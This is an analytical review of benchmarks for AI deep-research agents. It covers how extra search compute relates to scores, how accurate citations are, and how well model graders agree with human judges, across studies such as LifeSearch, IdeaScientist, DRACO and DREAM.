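*LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems on 203 research tasks from daily life and office work, about half in Chinese and half in English. One task is to find five years of population figures for the city of Kunshan, with sources that a planner could check. Each task has about 20 pass-or-fail criteria, roughly 40% of which include a specific number, event or document. The grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, takes the correct facts from the criteria and does not look anything up. Such a benchmark should reward searching more than a benchmark that tests only broad coverage would.

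Every system had the same search, page-reading and code tools, and ran at its maximum reasoning effort. An iteration is one step in which the model calls one or more tools or gives its final answer. These are the averages per task:

| System | Score | Iterations | Output tokens, whole run | Report length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.4% | 86.2 | 51,500 | 23,679 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.1% | 39.0 | 48,900 | 12,264 |
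| Hy4 Preview | 49.7% | 40.0 | 33,600 | 9,959 |
| GLM-5.3 | 49.2% | 22.3 | 49,300 | 10,381 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.5% | 25.0 | 33,100 | 9,166 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 46.9% | 21.1 | 30,400 | 9,189 |
| Kimi-K3 | 45.8% | 18.7 | 28,200 | 7,832 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 43.1% | 23.7 | 12,900 | 12,089 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.9% | 12.1 | 35,400 | 7,576 |
| Hy3 | 38.9% | 31.0 | 17,600 | 6,522 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.1% | 11.0 | 18,200 | 8,613 |
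| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 34.7% | 17.8 | 14,900 | 10,256 |

Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.76 between iterations and score, and 0.60 between report length and score. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures rank the systems in the same order. The same calculation for output tokens and score gives 0.80. With only 12 systems, the differences between these three correlations mean little.

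GPT-5.6 Sol ran almost eight times as many iterations as GLM-5.2 and scored 26 points higher. But it is also a stronger model, so it probably writes better search queries and more complete reports. It may also search for longer because it identifies more gaps in its results. It could therefore have both the most iterations and the highest score even if its last fifty iterations contributed nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models does not isolate the effect of extra searches.

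Three developers have an older and a newer model in the table, which gives a rough check:

| Older and newer model | Iterations | Gain in score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Hy3 to Hy4 Preview | 1.3 times as many | 10.8 |
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 2.0 times as many | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5 | 3.2 times as many | 14.2 |

In all three pairs, the newer model searched more and scored higher, but the gains were similar even though the increases in searching varied widely. Hy3 already took 31 iterations, so if searching were the main cause and had diminishing returns, Hy4 Preview's nine extra iterations should have added very little. Three pairs are not many, but they suggest that most of the improvement came from something other than extra searching. A direct test would stop GPT-5.6 Sol after 11 iterations and measure how far its score fell towards GLM-5.2's.

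Long reports did not always score well either. Doubao's reports were almost as long as Claude Opus 5's but scored 13 points lower. Gemini-3.6-Flash wrote slightly longer reports than Hy4 Preview but scored 15 points lower.

Some failures that Wang and colleagues describe happened after the agent had found what it needed. Hy4 Preview, asked for papers on winter wheat, listed one that was about spring wheat, according to its title. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, asked to profile a software project as of 20 July 2026, gave figures from 21 August and pointed out the date, although the task had ruled out anything later than July. More searching would not have corrected either mistake.

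### One system that writes research proposals

*IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) looks at compute within a single system, which removes differences between models. The system writes machine-learning research proposals, starting from a problem and a challenge, such as making one unchanged language model follow whichever safety rules are switched on for each request. One agent looks for what earlier work failed to solve, a second looks for a useful mechanism in other fields, and a third writes the proposal. A coordinating agent decides which of them works next. The proposals resemble research reports in that they are long, are based on a literature search, and have no single correct answer.

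The score has this form:

score = 0.85 × *g* × (quality + agreement + citation overlap) / 3 + 0.15 × compliance

A model grader scores quality from the proposal alone. Agreement and citation overlap compare the proposal with the published paper on the same problem. The validity check *g* is 1 if the proposal has every required part and cites only papers that the system has read, and 0 otherwise. Compliance covers rules such as not calling forbidden tools. The grader was Qwen3.6-27B, the same model the agents used in the budget test.

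Across ordinary runs, Liu and colleagues found no positive correlation between the score and the number of turns, output tokens or model calls. With specially trained agents, the correlation was slightly negative. They attribute this to harder papers taking more turns and still scoring lower. For example, an easy paper might take 30 turns and score 0.60, while a hard one takes 50 turns and scores 0.40. Ten more turns might have raised either score by 0.05, but comparing the two runs would suggest that extra turns lower scores.

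Difficulty therefore lowers the correlation here, whereas model strength raises it in LifeSearch. Neither correlation measures how much a given system would gain from a larger budget.

Liu and colleagues also mention that runs which fail the validity check early use little compute and score zero. This cannot help explain the missing correlation, because short runs with low scores would make it more positive. To explain it, difficulty would have to outweigh that effect, and they don't report a separate measure of difficulty that would show whether it does. The system attempted each problem eight times in training, so they could have held difficulty constant by comparing attempts at the same problem. But for the gap-finding agent they report only the overall correlation between turns and score, about −0.03.

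To measure the effect of compute directly, they ran the untrained version on the same 40 papers with three different limits on turns. The model, the search tool and the length allowed for each turn stayed the same. Between the lowest and highest limits, the results changed as follows:

| | Lowest limit | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Turns used by the coordinating agent | 34 | 55 |
| Proposals completed and valid | 60% | 100% |
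| Average score | 0.290 | 0.465 |

The average score rose by 60%. The researchers set the limits and used the same papers each time, so hard papers could not distort this comparison as they did the comparison across ordinary runs.

### Better proposals, or just more of them?

Liu and colleagues conclude that additional compute raises quality. But at the lowest limit, 16 of the 40 papers had no valid proposal, and their low scores pulled down the average. If those 16 scored zero, the other 24 averaged:

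0.290 / 0.60 ≈ 0.48

This is slightly above 0.465, the average for all 40 at the highest limit. On that reading, the extra turns let the system finish more proposals but did not improve the average finished proposal.

The paper does not settle whether failures counted as zero in this test. It says that failed runs "score zero", but in its discussion of the correlations. The scoring formula removes only the first part of the score when a proposal fails the validity check, so a failed run can keep up to 0.15 for compliance. If all 16 kept the full 0.15, the 24 valid proposals averaged:

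(0.290 − 0.40 × 0.15) / 0.60 ≈ 0.38

The average valid proposal would then have improved by about 0.08 with the higher limit. The truth is probably between the two cases, because a run that leaves out required parts should also lose some compliance points. Completing every proposal without changing the quality of valid ones would explain about half of the total gain if failures kept 0.15, and all of it if they scored zero.

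The two averages also cover different papers. The 24 papers the system finished with few turns were probably easier, while the average at the highest limit also includes the 16 harder ones. If those 16 averaged 0.40 at the highest limit, the other 24 must have averaged about 0.51, which is better than before even if failures had scored zero. Publishing both scores for the same 24 papers would show whether their proposals improved.

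So the test is good evidence that the system needs enough turns to finish, but weak evidence that more turns improve a finished proposal. With its normal limits, the same system produced a proposal that could be scored for all 277 problems in the main evaluation, so compute beyond those limits can't help by preventing unfinished proposals.

In LifeSearch, GPT-5.6 Sol and Doubao sometimes ended a run by asking the user a question. Nobody was there to answer, so they produced no report. A test that raises the budget should therefore give the share of runs that produce a report separately from the quality of those reports.

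Training improved IdeaScientist without extra compute. The trained version scored slightly higher than the untrained one in the main evaluation (74.6% against 73.5%) and used 11% fewer output tokens per proposal.

### The same model inside a research product

*DRACO*, a benchmark by Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) for the search company Perplexity, compares commercial research agents. Its 100 tasks come from real requests to Perplexity's own agent, which a language model then rewrote to be more specific. A rubric has about 39 criteria on average, half of them about factual accuracy, and Gemini-3-Pro did the main grading:

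| System | Score | Input tokens | Output tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity with Opus 4.6 | 70.5% | 779,000 | 8,800 | 4 min |
| Perplexity with Opus 4.5 | 67.2% | 769,000 | 14,300 | 8 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.8% | 691,000 | 8,100 | 3 min |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0% | 316,000 | 22,100 | 10 min |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 52.1% | 45,000 | 24,900 | 30 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.7% | 669,000 | 6,200 | 3 min |
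| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 41.9% | 41,000 | 12,600 | 24 min |

The correlation between compute and score depends on how one measures compute. In this table, the rank correlation with score is 0.89 for input tokens, zero for output tokens and −0.29 for time. There are only seven systems, and four of them use just two models, so these correlations are weak evidence of whether compute helps.

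Comparisons between rows that share a model are more useful. With Opus 4.6, Perplexity's agent scored 10.7 points higher than the same model with ordinary search and code tools, while using 13% more input tokens and 8% more output tokens. With Opus 4.5, the agent scored 20.5 points higher and used 15% more input tokens, but more than twice as many output tokens. The small differences in input suggest that the agent's advantage came mainly from how it searched and organized its work. However, Perplexity also has its own search technology, and Zhong and colleagues say that differences in tools make it hard to attribute the scores to particular components.

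Changing the model also raised scores. Without Perplexity's agent, Opus 4.6 scored 13.1 points higher than Opus 4.5 with 3% more input tokens. Within Perplexity's agent, Opus 4.6 scored 3.3 points higher, wrote less, and finished in about half the time.

Perplexity wrote the benchmark and came first on it, which is a reason for caution. But Zhong and colleagues chose requests whose users had been unhappy with Perplexity's answers, and they sent a rubric back for revision if Perplexity's agent scored above 90% on it. Both choices should have made the benchmark harder for Perplexity.

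The size of the advantage depends on the grader. Perplexity's agent running on Opus 4.6 led Opus 4.6 with ordinary tools by 10.7 points when Gemini-3-Pro graded, 7.7 with GPT-5.2 and 5.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three graders ranked the same four systems highest, in the same order, but they disagreed about the systems below them. Gemini-3-Pro scored OpenAI's o3 agent five points above Opus 4.5, while Sonnet 4.5 scored it nine points below.

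### What developers publish about their larger budgets

Developers have since reported their own DRACO scores for newer models. Steel.dev, which runs a leaderboard of published results, lists these:

| Model | Score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.7% | Anthropic |
| MiniMax M3 | 73.2% | MiniMax |

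Anthropic ran its models at maximum effort, so its rows compare models rather than budgets. The closest comparison within one model is for Opus 4.8, which scored 80.4% when it summarized its earlier work during long runs and 80.6% when it did not. Summarizing changes how the model handles a long run, not how much compute it may use.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded all four models. Perplexity's score of 70.5% is on the same leaderboard, but Gemini-3-Pro assigned it, and the three graders in Zhong and colleagues' test gave Perplexity's system scores from 50.4% to 75.5%. MiniMax's lead of less than three points over Perplexity is therefore weak evidence of which agent writes better reports.

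Google sells two research modes that differ mainly in how much compute they use. Haas and Tadepalli (2026), in *Deep Research Max*, announced a standard agent designed for speed and a "Max" agent that spends longer searching, reasoning and refining its report. Both use Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents*. An unofficial guide, *Deep Research vs Max*, gives approximate figures for each:

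| | Deep Research | Deep Research Max |
|---|---|---|
| Searches per run | 80 | 160 |
| Input tokens per run | 250,000 | 900,000 |
| Time | 5–10 minutes | Up to 60 minutes |
| Cost per run | $1.22 | $3–7 |
| BrowseComp | 61.9% | 85.9% |

If these figures are right, Max scored 24 points higher than the standard agent on short answers, with the same underlying model. The standard agent gained less than three points over the previous release, which scored 59.2% according to Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research*. The two modes may also differ in their instructions or in how they combine results, so the larger budget may not explain the whole 24-point difference.

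Haas and Tadepalli don't compare the modes this way for reports. Their evidence is an internal expert evaluation comparing the April 2026 release with the December 2025 release. They say Max consults many more sources than the December agent and catches details the earlier agent missed. But the new release also brought a new model, so a preference for its reports cannot show what the larger budget added. At the guide's prices, running both modes on all 100 DRACO tasks would cost at most about $820 before grading.

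## Citations that do not support the text, and scores that do not show it

An agent that reads more pages can cite more of them, but a citation helps the reader only if the page supports the statement. Neither RACE nor the ResearchRubrics grader checks for that support, so an agent's score could rise with extra searching while its citations became less reliable.

### Measuring citation accuracy

DeepResearch Bench scores citations separately, with a procedure called FACT. A model extracts each cited statement from the report and the web address cited for it, software fetches the page, and a model judges whether the page supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of statement–page pairs that pass. FACT also measures "effective citations", the average number of passing pairs per report.

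A sentence-citation pair can fail for different reasons. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) uses one label for sentences that the agent's sources do not fully support, and other labels for supported sentences whose citations are missing or incomplete. Only the first label suggests that the agent made something up. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that existing report benchmarks do not check whether a cited web address exists.

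Citation accuracy also ignores uncited statements. A report that makes 100 factual claims and cites only one of them, correctly, has a citation accuracy of 100%. Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, therefore combine the share of claims with a citation (*A*) and the accuracy of the cited ones (*C*):

citation integrity = 2*AC* / (*A* + *C*)

The report with one good citation would score about 2%.

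Statements with several sources are harder to score. Suppose a report says that a company's sales doubled between 2020 and 2024, and cites one page for each year. Neither page supports the statement alone, so FACT counts two failures. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) estimated how much this matters for DualGraph, a research agent that maps what it has learned to find gaps. Across DeepResearch Bench, 58% of DualGraph's citations passed when judged individually, compared with 61% for a version without the map. When a model judged all of a statement's citations together in 20 randomly chosen cases, accuracy was about 90% for both versions.

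Judging a statement's citations together is more lenient, though. A statement with ten citations passes if one page supports it, and the reader may have to open all ten to find that page. Both figures are useful, but the individual one measures how many citations support their statements, while the joint one measures how many statements are supported by their citations. A citation accuracy of 60% therefore does not mean that the agent invented 40% of its cited statements.

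### High quality scores with weak citations

Zhu and colleagues give both kinds of score for FS-Researcher, run with three different models, and for other systems on DeepResearch Bench. The last column is an estimate from the two columns before it:

| System | RACE score | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report | Unsupported citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS-Researcher (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 53.94 | 76.17% | 140 | 44 |
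| FS-Researcher (GPT-5) | 52.76 | 60.04% | 113 | 75 |
| FS-Researcher (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 52.51 | 78.20% | 57 | 16 |
| WebWeaver (Qwen3) | 50.80 | 75.72% | 153 | 49 |
| EnterpriseDeepResearch (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 50.62 | 72.50% | – | – |
| LangChain Open Deep Research (GPT-5) | 50.60 | 34.74% | 22 | 42 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 49.71 | 78.30% | 165 | 46 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.45 | 75.01% | 40 | 13 |

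LangChain's agent scored four points higher than OpenAI's on RACE, but only about a third of its citations passed, compared with three quarters of OpenAI's. Across the eight systems, the rank correlation between RACE score and citation accuracy is about 0.05. A system's RACE score is therefore a poor guide to its citation accuracy, although eight systems are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

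Some of the gap may come from how GPT-5 places its citations. Zhu and colleagues warn that the model tends to put several together at the end of a paragraph, so the extraction step may match a statement with the wrong page. This explanation would fit the table, where the two systems that use GPT-5 have the lowest citation accuracy.

The choice of model is probably not the whole explanation. FS-Researcher and LangChain's agent both used GPT-5, but their citation accuracy differed by 25 points. DualGraph's citation accuracy was about the same with GPT-4.1 (56%) as with GPT-5 (58%). How each system makes the model keep track of its sources probably matters too.

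A system's quality score can also rise while its citation accuracy falls. With GPT-5, adding the map to DualGraph raised its RACE score from 51.17 to 53.08 but lowered its citation accuracy from 61.2% to 57.6%. Its reports gained about 30 citations each, of which roughly 14 passed, a lower rate than before. But the joint check found no difference between the two versions, so the extra citations may have come from statements that combine several sources.

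### What happens as tool calls increase

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured citation accuracy at different search limits. They limited research agents running GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to 2, 10, 30, 50, 70, 100 or 150 tool calls. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the statement that cited it. A model made the last two judgments, and the researchers calibrated its fact checks by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

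More than 92% of the links worked and led to relevant pages at every limit. Factual support fell:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: supported | Fewest pairs that fit | Claude Opus 4.6: supported | Fewest pairs that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 14 | 80.0% | 5 |
| 10 | 45.9% | 98 | 74.4% | 39 |
| 30 | 43.0% | 135 | 69.2% | 13 |
| 50 | 38.0% | 142 | 61.2% | 49 |
| 70 | 35.5% | 107 | 61.7% | 47 |
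| 100 | 37.2% | 43 | 58.7% | 46 |
| 150 | 16.7% | 120 | 57.9% | 19 |

Onweller and colleagues summarize this as an average drop of about 42%, which is the mean of a 62 percentage point fall for GPT-5.4 and a 22 point fall for Opus 4.6. They attribute the drop to information overload, in which a model with more material to combine more often confuses which page a fact came from.

They do not say how many statements or queries lie behind each percentage. The "fewest pairs" columns give the smallest number of statement–page pairs that would produce all three published percentages at each limit, assuming the three checks covered the same pairs. The real numbers could be larger. If they are close to these, the result for Opus 4.6 is fragile, because 80% at the two-call limit would be four statements out of five, and one more failure would have made it 60%, about the same as with 150 calls. The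 steady decline across the limits in between is weak evidence of a real effect.

For GPT-5.4, the fall is so large that chance is a less likely explanation, but most of it happened in two steps. Support fell by 33 points between 2 and 10 calls and by 20 points between 100 and 150, but by only 9 points during the tenfold increase from 10 to 100.

Several things other than overload could produce such a fall, including a larger number of claims in the reports. With two calls, an agent has few pages to cite and may write few cited statements. If the smallest counts are right and the number of queries was the same, GPT-5.4 had 11 supported statements out of 14 at the two-call limit and 45 out of 98 at ten. The supported share fell sharply, but the reader got about four times as many supported statements, along with many more unsupported ones. A larger number of claims would not explain the final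 drop, because on the same assumptions GPT-5.4 had 54 supported statements out of 142 at 50 calls and only 20 out of 120 at 150.

The claims may also have become harder to support. An agent with two calls might cite a company's website for what the company sells, while one with a hundred might cite ten pages for its market share in particular years. Some evidence suggests that harder tasks can lead to both more searching and lower accuracy. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) had three models write bibliography entries for published papers. GPT-5 consulted a median of 30 sources for popular papers and about 65 for recent or rarely cited ones. The models searched for nearly every recent paper but got only 65% of the details in those entries right.

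In that study the models decided how much to search, whereas Onweller and colleagues set the search limits. If they used the same queries at every limit, difficult queries should not distort their comparison. But the agent still chose which statements to make, and its statements could have become more specific as it found more material.

The scoring method may also explain part of the drop in measured support. When a passage ends with a citation, Onweller and colleagues apply it to every preceding uncited sentence in the passage. If longer research leads an agent to write longer passages with citations grouped at the end, more sentences get checked against pages the agent wasn't citing for them. GPT-5.4 may have this habit, which Zhu and colleagues noticed in GPT-5, and that would help explain why its measured support fell so much further than Opus 4.6's. The fact check also gives no credit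 for partial support, while *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores full, partial and no support separately.

Onweller and colleagues also compared 14 models and concluded that developers whose models cite more have lower factual accuracy. Zhu and colleagues' table does not show that pattern, since Gemini Deep Research had both the most supported citations and the highest accuracy.

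So the experiment gives a good reason to worry that extra searching makes citations less reliable, but it does not establish overload as the cause. A better test would have an agent write a report after ten calls, let it continue to a hundred, and check whether citations supported the statements in both versions less well in the second. FS-Researcher's reports from three, five and ten rounds of gathering would also help test this, since the same model wrote them about the same queries.

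The level of citation accuracy is less in doubt than the trend. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2026), a separate audit of commercial search and research agents, found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across systems.

### Planting errors to test the graders

To find out whether graders notice errors, researchers take a report, introduce a known fault, and compare the scores of the two versions.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026), by researchers at Yale and IBM, includes 200 such pairs of reports. A model rewrote one passage of each report to add a particular kind of fault and left the rest alone. Two people then confirmed that the fault was in the edited version and not in the original. Each grader scored the two versions separately, and it succeeded only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. These are some of the 14 graders tested:

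| Grader | All faults in reports | Faithfulness faults |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-codex | 47.5% | 51.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46.5% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 43.5% | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 6.0% |

Even the best grader gave the flawed report a lower score less than half the time. Newer or more expensive models were not always better at grading. GPT-5-mini beat GPT-5.4, and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B came within a point of the best grader.

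For these graders, a success rate below 50% can still match or beat guessing, because equal scores count as failures, and a grader that uses only a few whole numbers will often give two nearly identical reports the same score. But some of the successes may be luck. A grader that scored at random and gave equal scores a fifth of the time would succeed on 40% of the pairs. Publishing how often each grader preferred the flawed report would help separate detection from luck.

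Each planted fault also affected only one passage of a long report, so it may be reasonable for the overall score not to change much. But if extra compute improves a report by fixing a few passages, graders need to detect changes of that size. The study found that graders did better when they judged individual passages or steps than when they scored everything at once.

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added increasing amounts of factual error to open-ended answers and measured how closely scores tracked the errors. Asking a model for a score was less reliable than more explicit methods. Scores from one method that added a test of whether one text follows from another had a correlation of −0.82 with the amount of error, where −1 would be perfect.

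### Well-cited falsehoods

Ben Avraham and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services, planted errors that citation checks cannot catch. They collected 15 pairs of claims, each with a true and a false version, and gave every false claim a page that supports it. One false claim, citing a 2019 study, was that 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity. The true version put illicit activity at less than 1% of cryptocurrency volume.

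The researchers then replaced more and more of the true claims with false ones. FACT's citation accuracy stayed at about 100%, even when every claim was false. They had chosen pages that would pass the check, so this outcome was guaranteed. It still illustrates a real limit of the metric, because a report can cite every source accurately and be wrong if its sources are wrong or out of date.

Their own grader, DREAM, searches the web for itself. To score factual accuracy, it works as follows:

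1. It extracts the 30 most important factual claims from the report.
2. It writes neutral search queries for each one, such as "current inflation rate" rather than "inflation dropped to 2%", so that the results are not biased towards the claim.
3. It collects passages that support the claim and passages that contradict it.
4. It labels the claim as supported, partially supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

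If *S*, *P* and *C* are the numbers of supported, partially supported and contradicted claims, the score is:

factuality = (*S* + 0.5*P*) / (*S* + *P* + *C*)

DREAM's score fell almost in line with the share of false claims, but this was an easy test for a grader with search. The false claims include that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landings were staged and that people use 10% of their brains. Corrections to these are easy to find online, and a good model would probably reject many of them from memory. The experiment therefore does not show how much of DREAM's advantage came from searching and how much from judging whether a claim is true at all. The researchers also gave the claims directly to the graders rather than placing them in full reports.

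The formula also leaves out unverifiable claims, so an agent could add many obscure ones without lowering its factuality score. Longer searches may turn up more of these claims.

### Outdated reports and bad arguments

A test with outdated reports gives better evidence that search helps a grader. Ben Avraham and colleagues chose 20 topics that had changed recently and had an agent write three reports on each. One used current information from December 2025, and the others used only pages published before January 2025 or January 2024. DREAM searched for the key facts on each topic and turned them into a checklist. These are the average scores:

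| Information available | RACE comprehensiveness | RACE insight | DREAM coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 79.4 |
| January 2025 | 50.0 | 48.8 | 44.8 |
| January 2024 | 44.8 | 41.7 | 22.3 |

Losing almost a year of information made no difference to the average comprehensiveness score. On the question about the current pope, the January 2024 report, written as if the change of pope in 2025 had not happened, scored 55.8 for comprehensiveness, while the current report scored 48.3. Their DREAM scores were 0 and 64, respectively. Part of the fall in RACE scores in the last row comes from a single report on the war in Sudan that scored zero. Without it, the average comprehensiveness score would be 47.2.

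The criteria explain the difference. For a question about the deadline for selling TikTok's US business, a RACE criterion is whether the report gives the deadline and explains possible extensions, so a report with an old deadline can meet it. DREAM's checklist requires the report to give 23 January 2026, the deadline at the time. Even with DREAM, the January 2025 report scored higher than the current one on two of the 20 topics.

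Extra searching often finds newer information, but a grader with fixed, general criteria may give no credit for it and so understate the value of the extra compute. For example, an agent's tenth round of searching might replace last year's deadline with the current one without raising the report's score.

Ben Avraham and colleagues also tested how scores respond to bad reasoning. For each of ten questions, such as how a 10% price cut would affect next month's sales, they generated a sound report and a flawed one from the same sources. The flawed reports read just as smoothly but contained circular arguments, unsupported causal claims or selective evidence. RACE scores were about 9% lower for the flawed reports on average, while DREAM's reasoning scores were about 40% lower.

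The RACE formula exaggerates this contrast. If the sound report scored 50, a 9% drop would leave the flawed one at 45.5, which corresponds to a grade about 17% lower. RACE also rewards coverage and readability, which the flawed reports were meant to keep, whereas DREAM's reasoning score starts at 10 and loses points for logical gaps, so a smaller drop in RACE was appropriate. But several flawed reports scored higher than the sound ones, and neither the formula nor the other criteria would justify that.

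### What search adds to grading, and what it costs

A grader that searches can measure whether an agent shows its sources separately from whether its claims are true, while citation accuracy mixes the two. When Ben Avraham and colleagues used DREAM to compare three open-source agents, Smolagents Open Deep Research had the highest factuality score, at 58%, but a citation integrity of only 5%, because it rarely cited anything. LangChain's agent had the best citation integrity, at 16%, but the lowest factuality, at 45%, so choosing by citations alone would have selected the least factual agent.

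*DeepFact* (2026) describes a similar grader for individual claims. It reads the whole report for context, since a sentence such as "this fell by half" means little alone. It then runs broad searches to find relevant documents and uses narrower questions to extract the details.

Grading this way takes far more work than asking a model for a score, since checking 30 claims takes dozens of searches per report. Ben Avraham and colleagues acknowledge the added cost and delay, and note that the search tool can bias the results. A grader that uses the same search engine as the agent may find the same misleading page and confirm the agent's mistake. Its scores can also change as the web changes, so it is harder to compare a report written today with one written last year.

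## How closely model graders match human judges of reports

Planted errors show whether a grader notices one known fault, but extra compute usually changes a report in many small ways at once, and there is no list of which changes were improvements. So researchers have people and models judge the same reports and measure how often they agree. In some studies, model graders match people better than people match each other, and in others they fall well short. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things.

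### Verdicts on single criteria

Sharma and colleagues had nine people judge 303 reports against the ResearchRubrics criteria, then had three models judge the same reports. They treated people's verdicts as the answer key, calculated an F1 score for each possible verdict (such as "satisfied"), and averaged these scores to get macro F1. These are the ranges across reports from three research products:

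| Grader | Yes/no verdicts | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.54–0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72–0.76 | 0.56–0.57 |

Even with yes/no verdicts, the graders were 12 to 17 points below the best agreement between people.

Sharma and colleagues conclude from the drop of nearly 20 points that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart. But some of the drop comes simply from having three verdicts instead of two. A grader that guessed at random, using each verdict as often as people do, would get a macro F1 of 0.5 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three. With yes/no verdicts, the real graders got about half of the way from guessing to perfect agreement, compared with about a third of the way with partial credit. So partial credit does make grading less reliable, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

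The wording of a criterion made more difference than the choice of grader. Adding a short example to each criterion raised the yes/no figures by one to three points. The figures fell by about 20 points when a model rewrote the criteria at greater length, probably because the rewriting changed the meaning of some criteria.

### Approving a grader's reasons

*A Tale of Two Graphs* reports a much higher figure. Five people with research experience reviewed a grader's work on ten DeepResearch Bench reports, five from OpenAI's agent and five from DualGraph. For each of 254 criteria, they read the grader's score and reasoning, then marked them "reasonable" or "unreasonable". They chose "reasonable" 97.5% of the time, and all five approved the score on 88.6% of the criteria.

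This is a much easier test for a grader to pass, because a person who has just read a plausible argument for a score of 8 is more likely to accept 8 than to choose it independently. Including a few deliberately wrong scores, each with a plausible argument, would have shown how much of the approval was deference to the grader.

Approval is also weak evidence of whether a grader can detect small improvements. A reader could find both 8 and 8.5 reasonable for the same report, so the study cannot show whether the grader would score the better of two similar reports higher.

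### Financial analysts and a panel of models

*FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. All six judged 4,052 yes/no items, each on whether a particular report met a particular criterion.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

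κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the judges agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. These are the averages over pairs of judges:

| Pair | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A model and an analyst | 84.8% | 0.694 |
| Two analysts | 81.1% | 0.622 |

A model can agree with analysts more often than they agree with each other if it makes fewer random mistakes. Suppose that each analyst independently gives the right answer 90% of the time and the model does so 95% of the time. Two analysts would then agree on 82% of items (0.9² + 0.1²), while the model and an analyst would agree on 86% (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1).

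The size of the models' lead is uncertain because the paper's figures are slightly inconsistent. By its counts, all three analysts gave the same answer on 3,112 items. On the other 940, they must have split two to one, since each answered yes or no. Two analysts would then agree 84.5% of the time on average. The counts also imply that a model and an analyst agreed on 85% to 87% of items, which would make the models' lead one to three points instead of nearly four. Missing answers might explain the discrepancy.

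The abstract gives a higher figure, 98.67%, but it leaves out the hard cases because it covers only the 2,867 items on which the analysts were unanimous and so were the models.

Luan and colleagues also gave one model the same reports and criteria three times. About 9% of its verdicts changed at least once. This share was highest for verdicts on insight, at 10.0%, and lowest for those on instruction following, at 6.9%.

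Choosing only criteria that graders apply consistently can leave some that every product already meets, and these cannot show improvement. From 14,450 model-written criteria, Luan and colleagues kept the 3,687 on which all three models agreed about every report. They then removed 1,056 of these because all ten products already met them.

### When graders agree with one another

Using several graders helps only if they don't make the same mistakes. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested this on 1,182 short answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models scored each answer on three criteria: task quality (whether the answer met the task's verifiable requirements), linguistic acceptability and hallucinations. The researchers class the last two as subjective.

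On all three criteria, the models agreed with one another more than they agreed with people. This alone does not show that the models share a blind spot, because it would also happen if people simply made more random mistakes. If both groups judge the same quality and each judge's mistakes are independent, the agreement between a model and a person should be about the geometric mean of the agreement within each group:

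expected agreement ≈ √(model–model agreement × person–person agreement)

The table applies this to both studies. The finance row uses kappa, and its model–model figure is estimated from the counts of unanimous items. The other rows use correlations, which are on a different scale, so the useful comparison is within each row.

| Criteria | Two models | Two people | Model and person, expected | Model and person, measured |
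|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance reports | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

On the finance criteria, the models and analysts seem to have judged nearly the same thing. On the two subjective criteria, the models agreed with each other about as much as people did, but their shared view differed from what people valued. Mukherjee and colleagues found that averaging more models brings the scores closer to the models' shared view rather than the human one.

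The exact figures probably don't apply to research reports, because these answers are short and many models are weaker in these languages than in English. The difference between checkable and subjective criteria probably does apply. A criterion such as "identifies at least five domains of society" is close to task quality, while "insight" in RACE is a matter of judgment. FS-Researcher's last five rounds of gathering raised its insight score more than its comprehensiveness score, so much of that gain was in a score that graders assign less reliably.

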